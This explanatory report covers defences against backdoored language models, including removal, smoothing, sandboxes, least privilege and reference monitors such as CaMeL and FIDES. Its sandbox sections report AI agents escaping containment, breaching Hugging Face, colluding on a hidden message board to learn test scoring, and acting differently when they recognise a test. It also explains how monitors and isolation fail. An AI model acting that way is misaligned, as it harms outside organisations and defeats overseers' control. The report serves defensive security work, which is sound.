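Language models were much harder to repair. The highest fidelity on the leaderboard in late December 2024 was 0.52, and that entry still left an average attack success rate of 66%. Another entry had the lowest rate, 40.5%, but its models scored about 25% on MMLU, the score expected from guessing among four answers.

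Reese and colleagues conclude that complete removal is still unsolved. Even after treatment, they write, "defenders cannot be certain that the model is completely clean". Later studies by Kim and colleagues and by Huang and colleagues report better results on language models, but the results are not directly comparable because the researchers planted the backdoors themselves.

### What certified mitigation guarantees

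A certified defence comes with a proof that it withstands every attack of a stated kind, including ones nobody has tried. The usual technique is randomised smoothing, in which the defender runs the model on many slightly altered copies of an input and takes the most common answer. If that answer leads by a large enough margin, no sufficiently small change to the input can alter it.

Smoothing's guarantee covers whether an answer is stable, not whether it is right. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that smoothing assumes the model is right about most inputs close to a given input. An attacker can make the model wrong on all of these nearby inputs without noticeably lowering its overall accuracy. Smoothing would then return the attacker's answer, and might certify it as stable.

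Another version adds noise during training, which can make the model less sensitive to poisoned examples. This may help a developer, but not someone who receives a finished checkpoint.

### Removing a backdoor without detecting it

Goldwasser and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the 2022 proofs of undetectable backdoors, showed that a defender can sometimes remove a backdoor that nobody can detect. They compare this to washing one's hands, which removes germs without finding them first.

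One method runs the model on random inputs and uses the outputs to calculate the answer for the original input. Suppose the correct rule is y = 2x + 1, so that an input of 3 should give 7, but a backdoor makes the model output 100. The defender tries 5 and 8 instead and gets 11 and 17. The line through those two points gives 7 at x = 3. The defender repeats this with other random points and takes the median, so a few corrupted outputs don't change the result.

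Real inputs have many dimensions, so the defender queries the model at two random points on a line through the original input. Each point, taken alone, is equally likely to fall anywhere in the allowed range, so an attacker who corrupts only a small share of inputs can't steer the queries toward them. The number of queries doesn't grow with the number of dimensions, whereas learning the rule from scratch would take more examples as that number rises. However, small errors in the model's outputs can grow roughly in proportion to the number of dimensions.

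The guarantee makes no security assumption about the model, but it has two conditions:

- The model must be accurate on ordinary inputs. The defender can check this with a modest number of test examples.
- The task itself must have a suitable known structure. The proofs cover rules close to a straight line or a polynomial, and some yes-or-no rules such as shallow decision trees, with inputs spread evenly over a known range. The attacker must not control the task.

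If both hold, the defender gets nearly the same answers a clean model would give, even on inputs the attacker chose. The answers can still contain a clean model's ordinary mistakes.

Nobody has shown that writing code or running an agent has the required structure. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that no such shortcut works for every task. If the correct answers follow no pattern, replies to other inputs can't be used to work out the correct answer for the one in question, and cleaning the model takes about as much work as learning the task again.

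### Why other triggers may still work

A repaired model that ignores the known trigger may still respond to others, because an attacker may have planted several backdoors. Huang and colleagues unlearned one known backdoor in models that had up to four. The remaining backdoors then had attack success rates below 5% in 52 of 60 tests, and 5% or higher in the other eight.

A treatment can also block the payload without removing everything the model learned. Huang and colleagues still found traces of the original trigger in the middle layers of a treated model that behaved normally. Khilar's backdoor kept working after every weight that had revealed its trigger was restored.

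Treatment may leave traces of a backdoor that make it easier to restore. *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024) warns that a low attack success rate after treatment doesn't prove that the backdoor is gone. In *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026), attacks on models treated by pruning regained a high success rate after the models were trained on as few as 50 poisoned examples. An attacker would need a new way to influence the model's training, which might be possible if a company regularly fine-tunes the model on outside data.

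### When to discard the model

Repair makes sense only if it costs much less than getting a clean model. A company that downloaded a tampered copy of a popular model may be able to replace it for free with the original developer's release, after verifying its signature. If the tampering came from a fine-tuning contractor, the company can fine-tune the trusted base model again with data it has checked. In both cases, it should stop using the tampered checkpoint but keep it as evidence.

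Discarding the model is also safer when someone planted the backdoor deliberately and the model runs an agent that can do serious damage. An attacker who planted one backdoor could have planted others, and no current test can rule them out. Even for the known trigger, if 200 test prompts produce no payload, the true success rate could still be as high as about 1.5%.

The choice is harder for a developer whose own pretraining data was poisoned, because starting again is expensive. If the developer saved and signed checkpoints during training, it may be able to restart from one that predates the poisoned data. Otherwise, it may have to repair the model and assume it could still be compromised.

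## Sandboxes and limited permissions

A company that keeps using a model it cannot fully trust can limit the damage by restricting what the model can access. An agent can delete a database only if its tools have access to that database, whatever its weights contain.

Sandboxes and limited permissions work even if nobody has found the backdoor or its trigger. They also protect against harm that an agent does for other reasons, such as a mistake or a malicious instruction in a web page. But they apply only to damage done through tools, not to bad advice that a person follows.

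The usual rule for setting permissions is least privilege, which gives each person or program only the access its task requires, and only while the task lasts. An agent that repairs failing tests has to read and edit one project and run its tests, but it doesn't need the payroll records or permission to change the company's website. Zeng and colleagues advise companies to keep credentials, sensitive files and production systems (the ones that serve real customers) out of an agent's reach unless it needs them.

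### The layers of a sandbox

The simplest layer is process isolation, in which the operating system limits the files a program may open and the connections it may make. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a sandbox of this kind for the coding agent Claude Code. The agent can read files, but it can write only inside its workspace, and it has no network access by default.

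A container gives a program its own files and its own list of running processes, so the program normally can't see the rest of the machine. But an ordinary container shares the machine's kernel, the core of the operating system, and a flaw in the kernel may let a program escape. Anthropic's chat service, claude.ai, runs code in containers that use gVisor, software that handles most of a program's requests before they reach the kernel. Each container's files last for only one session.

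A virtual machine behaves like a separate computer with its own kernel. A program that takes over that kernel still has to get past the hypervisor, the software that divides the real machine's hardware between virtual ones. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, runs code in a virtual machine that has access only to its own settings folder and the workspace the user has selected. Access to a folder can also be limited, for example to reading only, or to editing without deleting.

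With a tampered model, where the commands run matters most. In Cowork, code written by the agent now runs inside a virtual machine, while the software that communicates with the model runs outside it. A company that has to load an untrusted pickle file should also load it in a sandbox.

Restrictions on outgoing connections limit where a program can send data and what it can download. A firewall or proxy blocks every destination except those on an approved list. The firewall or proxy should run outside the sandbox, because a program that took over the sandbox could otherwise rewrite the list.

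Credentials are the passwords, keys and tokens that prove who is making a request. A short-lived credential might work for one hour and one project, which makes it less useful to a thief but doesn't prevent misuse during that hour. Keeping credentials out of the sandbox is safer still. Cowork leaves the user's credentials in the computer's password store and gives the virtual machine a token with limited rights for that session. The company can cancel this token without affecting the user's account.

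Finally, a company can separate the agent from production systems by letting it work on a copy with invented customer data, so customers lose nothing if the agent deletes everything in the copy.

### A corrupted coding agent with less and less access

Suppose a company's coding agent has a backdoor. When the trigger appears, the agent either downloads and runs an attacker's program or damages the project it is working on. The table compares running the agent under a programmer's own account, in a container that holds the project but no credentials, and in the same container with no outgoing network access.

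| Possible harm | Full access | No credentials | No credentials or outgoing network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signing in to the company's other systems | Yes | No | No |
| Running a program downloaded from the attacker | Yes | Yes | No |
| Sending the project's source code to the attacker | Yes | Yes | No |
| Deleting or damaging the project's files | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Adding a security flaw to the code | Yes | Yes | Yes |

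With full access, the attacker's program can do almost anything the programmer can. Zeng and colleagues compare this to a remote login and note that two widely used open-source agent frameworks, OpenClaw and Hermes Agent, give agents full access by default.

Removing the credentials protects the company's cloud accounts and other projects, as long as those systems require a login. The downloaded program can still copy the source code and search the network for systems that don't require a password or have a known flaw.

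Without outgoing connections, the download fails and the source code can't be sent out. The failed attempt may also appear in the network log. The model can then do harm only by itself, with the files it was asked to edit. If it deletes them, the company can restore them from a backup outside the sandbox. A security flaw is harder to deal with because the company wants to use the edited code, and the flaw leaves the sandbox once a programmer accepts that code and runs it elsewhere.

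An exercise at Anthropic in February 2026 shows why the last two columns matter. A researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine work but included an instruction to send out the user's cloud credentials. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. The harmful action looked like part of an authorised task, as it would with a backdoor, although nobody had tampered with Claude's weights. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file access and outgoing connections would work in such a case.

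### The break-in at Hugging Face

The table assumes that the sandbox contains the model. In July 2026, sandboxes at OpenAI failed to contain AI agents while the company was measuring how well its models could hack, with some safeguards switched off. The agents had no direct internet access and could get software packages only from a service inside the company's network.

According to OpenAI's technical report, agents exploited previously unknown flaws in that service to reach the internet. There they found credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed. Between 11 and 13 July they used these credentials and flaws in Hugging Face's own systems to gain administrator-level access to a group of its production servers and download four private code repositories. The agents had started with no Hugging Face credentials, so withholding credentials protects less if an agent can find others.

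The sandboxes were also meant to isolate the agents from each other. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test was scored. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, had access to the messages and about 1,300 transcripts. However, some activity was missing from its data, and it relied on often-unreliable AI agents for much of the analysis.

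The number of agents made a rare discovery much more likely. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of them. If each of 30,000 agents had a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a way out, the chance that at least one would succeed is

1 − 0.9999³⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

One success could be enough, because an agent could post what it had found for the others to use.

Extra layers help only if one weakness doesn't defeat several of them. If two layers fail independently, each in 1% of attacks, both fail in only 0.01%. At OpenAI, one agent took control of the virtual machine around its sandbox, but the network controls blocked its attempt to reach the internet directly. It then got around them through the package service, which other agents had used to reach the internet the day before. The sandboxes had to allow connections to this service, so a flaw in it opened a way past the rest of the isolation.

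The company also had chances to stop the agents earlier, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. Staff traced the activity to the hacking test, but the on-call team advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, responders found that someone had taken administrator control of the package service. They rebuilt it and restarted the tests two days later. By 8 July, agents had used a different flaw to get back on the internet.

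OpenAI has since removed the package service from that environment. It now requires high-risk code to run in virtual machines, with separate network controls at the sandbox and for the wider group of servers. It is also adding controls to stop a compromised program from changing its own network limits.

### Other ways a boundary can fail

Some sandboxes fail because people set them up wrongly. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet.

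In another case, the testers had allowed internet access on purpose. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Internet access is no longer standard in the institute's cyber tests. The institute also offers a sandboxing toolkit for evaluating agents, and its *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* introduces a benchmark that measures whether agents can break out of containers.

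Attackers can also steal data through an approved destination. Someone reported to Anthropic that a malicious file could make Cowork upload a user's documents to a stranger's account. The upload went to Anthropic's own service, which was on the approved list because Cowork can't work without it. Anthropic fixed this by accepting only requests that carry the session's own token, and it now treats approval of an address as permission to use every function available there. The proxy that Anthropic had built itself failed, while the hypervisor and gVisor, which many others had tested for years, did not.

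None of these incidents is known to have involved tampered weights. The break-ins came from capable models pursuing their assigned tasks. A backdoor that only makes a model write one fixed command would not make it search for flaws in a sandbox, so even a modest boundary might stop the command. A backdoor in a highly capable model could be more dangerous if it gave the model a goal and the model used its full abilities to pursue it.

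### Anthropic's tests with weakened sandboxes

Anthropic has also measured how often its models use gaps they find in a sandbox. O'Rahilly and Kaviani (2026), in *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, describe a test that gives a model a routine task in a deliberately weakened sandbox, with something useful just outside. 杨 (2026) adds, in the news report *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统*, that the test has 26 types of flawed sandbox and more than 1,700 scenarios. A second, stronger sandbox surrounds each flawed sandbox to protect real systems.

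The newest models in the test, Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 series, reached outside or tried to in 21% to 32% of scenarios. They used what they found without reasonable authorisation in 0.6% to 1.6% of scenarios, compared with 25.8% for Mythos 5 and 12.7% for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic had already reported that Mythos 5.2 was less prone to escaping sandboxes in controlled tests when it released the model earlier that month (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*).

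These figures describe how models behave when there is a gap, not how often a well-built sandbox fails. The scenarios were designed to be tempting, and the models ran without the safeguards in Anthropic's products, so the rates in ordinary use could be very different. The models may also behave better when they recognise a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's separate behavioural audits, recognising a test appeared to influence Mythos 5.2's choices in 43% of transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. The post criticises the company for not estimating how much this changes the results.

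Training a model to respect boundaries gives a company limited protection against tampering, because an attacker who changes the weights can undo that training. One of the remedies in the Siren study has a similar weakness. Telling the models what kind of sandbox they were in, and to stop and report when they lacked access, cut attempts to reach outside by 68% to 96%. But this works only if the model follows instructions, and a backdoor may make it ignore them. Closing a gap in the sandbox itself works even if the model has been tampered with.

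### What isolation costs

Tighter limits make an agent less useful. Code that runs in claude.ai's containers can't touch the files on a user's computer, and anything it saves in the container is lost when the session ends. Cowork's first version ran the whole agent inside the virtual machine, so any start-up failure made the product unusable. Moving part of the agent outside made Cowork more reliable, and Anthropic judged the loss of security small. Some of Cowork's tools also had to move outside because they needed local databases.

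An agent may also respond to a missing permission by looking for a way around it. In May 2026, one of OpenAI's agents needed online files it could not open for a spreadsheet task, and it tried to get them through the package service. If someone had placed the files in the sandbox beforehand, the agent could have done the task without internet access. Least privilege therefore means giving an agent what its task requires as well as withholding the rest.

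Isolation can also make work easier. When Anthropic added the sandbox to Claude Code, the agent had to stop and ask for permission 84% less often, because most of its actions could no longer do much harm.

Sandboxing also makes monitoring harder for security teams. Endpoint software on the main computer treats Cowork's virtual machine as a single program and cannot record what happens inside it. Anthropic lets administrators collect event logs afterwards but acknowledges that these do not replace live monitoring. A company that relies on endpoint records needs to set up its own logging for the virtual machine before it deploys the agent.

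## Rules enforced outside the model

A sandbox limits what an agent can reach, but an agent allowed to send email can still send the wrong file to the wrong person. A further defence is a reference monitor, ordinary software that checks each action the model proposes against a set of rules and either carries it out or refuses.

The monitor can enforce its rules even if the model is untrustworthy. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, NVIDIA and several universities, treats the model as an untrusted component that might even have a backdoor in its weights. The monitor works only if every action passes through it and the agent cannot change it or its rules.

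### Allowed actions and human approval

The simplest rule is a list of tools the agent may use. It gives little protection, because the harm usually depends on how the agent uses a tool. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) compared four monitors on 33 attack variants. A list of allowed tools let 27 through, simple checks on the details of each action let 18 through, and stricter checks let 6 through. The fourth monitor, which tied each permission to the current task and restricted where confidential data could go, let 1 through.

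They also simulated a model that always obeys the attacker and tries every variant, which is the closest of their tests to corrupted weights. Instructions to resist had no effect on it. It took severe actions in 62% of episodes with the list of allowed tools and in none with the task-bound monitor. Even with the monitor, it did something unauthorised in 23% of episodes, such as putting a false statement in a report it was allowed to write. The study rates severity by the tool used, so a false report counts as minor regardless of its content.

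A system can require a person to approve the riskiest actions, but an agent can keep asking until a reviewer makes a mistake. If a reviewer wrongly approves one harmful request in ten, the chance of at least one wrong approval is 65% after 10 requests and 93% after 25. In the simulation by Aljumaily and colleagues, human review without a monitor failed to stop severe actions in at least 92.6% of episodes, even if reviewers never tired. One remedy is to refuse all further requests after a fixed number. With a limit of three and the same one-in-ten error rate, the chance of a wrong approval falls to 27%.

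An approval must also apply to one exact action. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) requires the system to tie an approval to every detail of the request that is relevant to the rules. Otherwise an agent could get approval to email one person and then email someone else.

### Rules that follow the data

A list of allowed actions does not account for where data came from. Information-flow control attaches labels to data and carries them along as the agent uses it. *SPA* (2026) describes confidentiality labels, which record how sensitive the data is or who may read it, and integrity labels, which record whether it is trustworthy.

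When an agent combines two documents, only people who may read both may read the result. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read the sales figures, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read a contract, then a summary of both may go only to Ben and Carla. The rule for integrity is that one untrusted source makes the whole result untrusted.

Typed outputs limit how much untrusted text can influence an agent. A separate model reads the text and may answer only in a fixed form, such as yes or no, or one choice from a list. A choice among k options carries log₂ k bits of information, so yes or no carries one bit. Such an answer cannot contain a hidden instruction, although it can still be wrong.

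### CaMeL step by step

Researchers developed most of these rules against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an agent will read. One of the best-known systems is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains it with a user who asks an agent to find Bob's address in the last email and send him a reminder about a meeting:

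1. A planning model reads the request, but not the email, and writes a short program in a restricted version of Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and fetches the email. It treats the email as untrusted.
3. A second model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns an email address. The interpreter accepts nothing else.
4. The interpreter records that the address came from the email, so the address is untrusted too.
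5. Before sending the reminder, the interpreter checks its rules. A known address passes, and for an unknown one it can ask the user.

Hidden instructions in the email cannot add a step to the program, because the planning model never reads them. They could still make the second model return the attacker's address, so the interpreter tracks where the address came from.

AgentDojo, a common benchmark for such systems, has 97 tasks in simulated office, banking, travel and chat applications, and 629 attack tests. Aljumaily and colleagues cite a result in which an agent completed 77% of tasks with CaMeL and 84% without a defence. Later studies found much larger drops. In *Trident* (2026), CaMeL cut completed tasks from 82.5% to 42.3% with GPT-4.1, and from 86.6% to 46.4% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that an agent with CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 tasks. No attack succeeded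 against CaMeL in either study, but Sonnet 4.5 also resisted every AgentDojo attack without it.

CaMeL's rules account for much of the drop in completed tasks. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, ran CaMeL on the banking tasks with and without its rules. With GPT-5.2, it completed 32 of 48 runs without the rules and 18 with them.

CaMeL has particular trouble when the agent must read something to learn what to do, as in "take care of what the caterer's email asks for". *Trident* reports that CaMeL with GPT-4.1 completed 116 of 1,215 runs on a benchmark made up almost entirely of such tasks. In 574 other runs, CaMeL's rules blocked an action because it depended on untrusted data, even though it contained nothing from the attacker.

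### FIDES and its successors

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes Microsoft's FIDES, which plans one step at a time. Software replaces untrusted results with names such as "email 1", which the planning model can pass to a tool without reading the contents. To find out whether an email requests a meeting, the planning model asks an isolated model a yes-or-no question. If the answer is yes, the isolated model extracts the date and time, and the planning model passes them to the calendar tool without seeing them.

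FIDES has two main rules. It blocks any action with serious consequences if untrusted data could have influenced the choice of action, and it sends data only to people allowed to read it. A policy can make an exception for yes-or-no answers. The table gives the share of AgentDojo tasks completed with the model GPT-4o when nobody was attacking:

| Type of task | Basic agent, no rules | Basic agent, with rules | FIDES, with rules |
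|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack messages | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Costa and colleagues counted 152 successful attacks on the basic agent without rules and none on FIDES with rules. Some of the tasks the agent could no longer complete under the rules were ones the rules should block, such as reading a file and following whatever payment instructions it contains.

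Microsoft has since added FIDES to its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents (*Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent*, 2026). *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes a successor, Prudentia, which gives the planning model the rules so that the model can look for a plan that needs fewer human approvals.

Trident, from November 2026, divides the work among three models: one plans, one reads untrusted text, and one writes rules for the task before the agent reads any untrusted data. An administrator's fixed rules also apply. Trident completed 64% to 84% of AgentDojo tasks under attack, depending on the model. It cost $0.10 to $0.24 per run on the harder benchmark, compared with at most about $0.05 for an undefended agent.

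Trident also limits how many bits of information can reach the planner from untrusted text, including from messages that an action succeeded or failed. With a limit of b bits, an attacker's text can steer the agent into at most 2ᵇ different courses of action. For example, one yes-or-no answer and one choice among three suppliers together carry about 2.58 bits, which allows six courses of action.

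### If the planning model is corrupted

CaMeL and FIDES protect an untampered planner from malicious text. FIDES assumes that its models are trustworthy, and Trident assumes that the attacker cannot change any weights. None of the tests above used a planner with a backdoor, so which protections would still work in that case must be inferred from the designs.

Keeping untrusted text away from the planner would block some triggers, such as one planted in a web page or an error message. It would not block a trigger in the user's own request, and in experiments by Hu and colleagues, triggers in requests worked far more often than planted strings. A company may also use the same corrupted model to read the untrusted text (Trident's tests used one model for all three jobs), and a trigger in an email could then make that model return a false answer in the correct form.

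Once triggered, the planner can propose a harmful action. FIDES labels an action according to what the planner has read. If the planner has read only the user's request, FIDES treats its action as trusted, even if the planner has inserted an attacker's address. FIDES still applies its rule about who may read the data.

| Protection | What it depends on | If the planner is corrupted |
|---|---|---|
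| Forbidden actions stay forbidden | The monitor and its fixed rules | Still works |
| Confidential data goes only to permitted readers | The interpreter and correct labels | Still works, apart from indirect leaks |
| Text in an email cannot add steps to the plan | Keeping the email away from the planner | Still works, but the planner can add harmful steps itself |
| The plan does what the user asked | The planner | Lost |
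| Rules written for one task are narrow enough | The model that writes them | Lost if that model is corrupted too |

Trident's limit of 2ᵇ courses of action gives little protection against a corrupted planner. At zero bits, the attacker's text cannot change what the agent does, but the planner may already have chosen something harmful. Trident also guarantees that no action can break the administrator's rules however the models behave, which is more useful here. If an action is within those rules and all its inputs are trusted, Trident approves it without asking the user, so a person might never see what a corrupted planner had chosen.

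Exceptions to the rules are another weak point. *APPA* (2026) notes that Prudentia lets the model choose between accepting untrusted data and asking a person. Garby and colleagues' own agent, Randori, lets the planning model mark some untrusted data as acceptable before it sees any. This helped Randori complete twice as many banking runs as CaMeL did with its rules on. Only 2 of 1,296 attacked runs went wrong, but a corrupted planner could grant itself the same exceptions.

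The interpreter can also have flaws. Garby and colleagues found two ways CaMeL's tracking could leak confidential data indirectly. Such flaws matter more if the planner is corrupted, because the planner writes the program that the interpreter runs. Randori's interpreter comes with computer-checked proofs that rule out this kind of tracking error.

### Proving that an output is safe

Those proofs cover the software around the model. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple and colleagues, proposes also proving that an AI system's effects will be safe. The approach has three parts: a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that checks a proof. Developers would have to provide such evidence themselves above some level of risk.

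Verifiers are appealing as a defence against tampered weights because they can check a model's output without an explanation of why the model produced it. A verifier can accept or reject a program based on whether its proof is correct, regardless of whether the model that wrote it was corrupted.

The usual objection is that a proof is only as good as the world model and the specification. A program's effect on a file is fairly easy to describe exactly, but its effect on a company's customers is not. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls it an open research problem to check that even simple agent rules match what people intended. The approach is therefore most practical for narrow claims, such as that a program never deletes a file.

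### Comparing answers from different models

Another way to check an output is to give a second model the same task and look for differences. Even two untampered models rarely write identical code, so comparing the commands, software packages and web addresses in their answers is more useful than comparing the full text.

Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, used a second model to check what the first had seen on a computer screen, reasoning that an image designed to fool one model often fails on another. But they also showed that an altered image could lead the first model to give an answer that looked right to the checker.

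Comparing models' answers to catch backdoors depends on the models having separate origins. Suppose one base model in 1,000 is tampered with. The chance that two unrelated base models are both tampered with is one in a million, and they would also need the same trigger and payload to agree on a harmful answer. If both models are fine-tunes of the same base, the chance is one in 1,000, and they may well share the trigger and payload too.

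Two models with different names may not be independent, because a company can adapt and rename a model without disclosing its origin. Even models with no common ancestor may have been trained on the same poisoned web pages.

### Code that names the wrong host

Suppose a company asks a coding agent for a program that sends each day's invoices to its accounting service. The agent writes a program that is correct except that it sends the invoices to an attacker's host. The agent has permission to write the file, and writing it sends no data, so a monitor built like CaMeL or FIDES would treat this as an ordinary file edit. The program sends the invoices later, when it runs on a company server that the agent's monitor doesn't cover.

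Inspecting the model beforehand might not help, since Bulut's method flagged none of the fine-tunes that changed one character of a host name. Other checks depend on what they compare the host with:

| Check | Could catch the wrong host if | Could miss it if |
|---|---|---|
| Human review | The reviewer looks up the correct host | The name looks right at a glance |
| Scan of the code for host names | The company keeps a list of approved hosts | The program assembles the name only when it runs |
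| Second model | It names the correct host | It has the same corrupted ancestor |
| Formal proof | The specification lists the permitted hosts | The specification requires only that the program send the invoices |
| Test with a stand-in accounting service | The test checks that the invoices arrive | The test skips the sending step |
| Limits on the server's outgoing connections | They allow only named hosts | The wrong host is one of them |

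A safer design does not let the model write the host. In Trident, which applies this principle to payments, the email may indicate which supplier to pay, but the account number has to come from the company's own supplier records. A company could also require every program to take host names from a central register, and reject code with host names written into it. The register would then need protection too. *Agenra* (2026) points out that a compromised directory can supply a wrong address even while the monitor follows its rules.

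The hardest case is a wrong host that the company has already approved, such as a storage service shared with thousands of other customers, because every check against a list of hosts would pass. A test would catch invoices that failed to reach the accounting service, but not an extra copy sent elsewhere. To stop the copy, the company would need a data-flow rule on the server where the program runs that allows invoices to go only to the accounting service.
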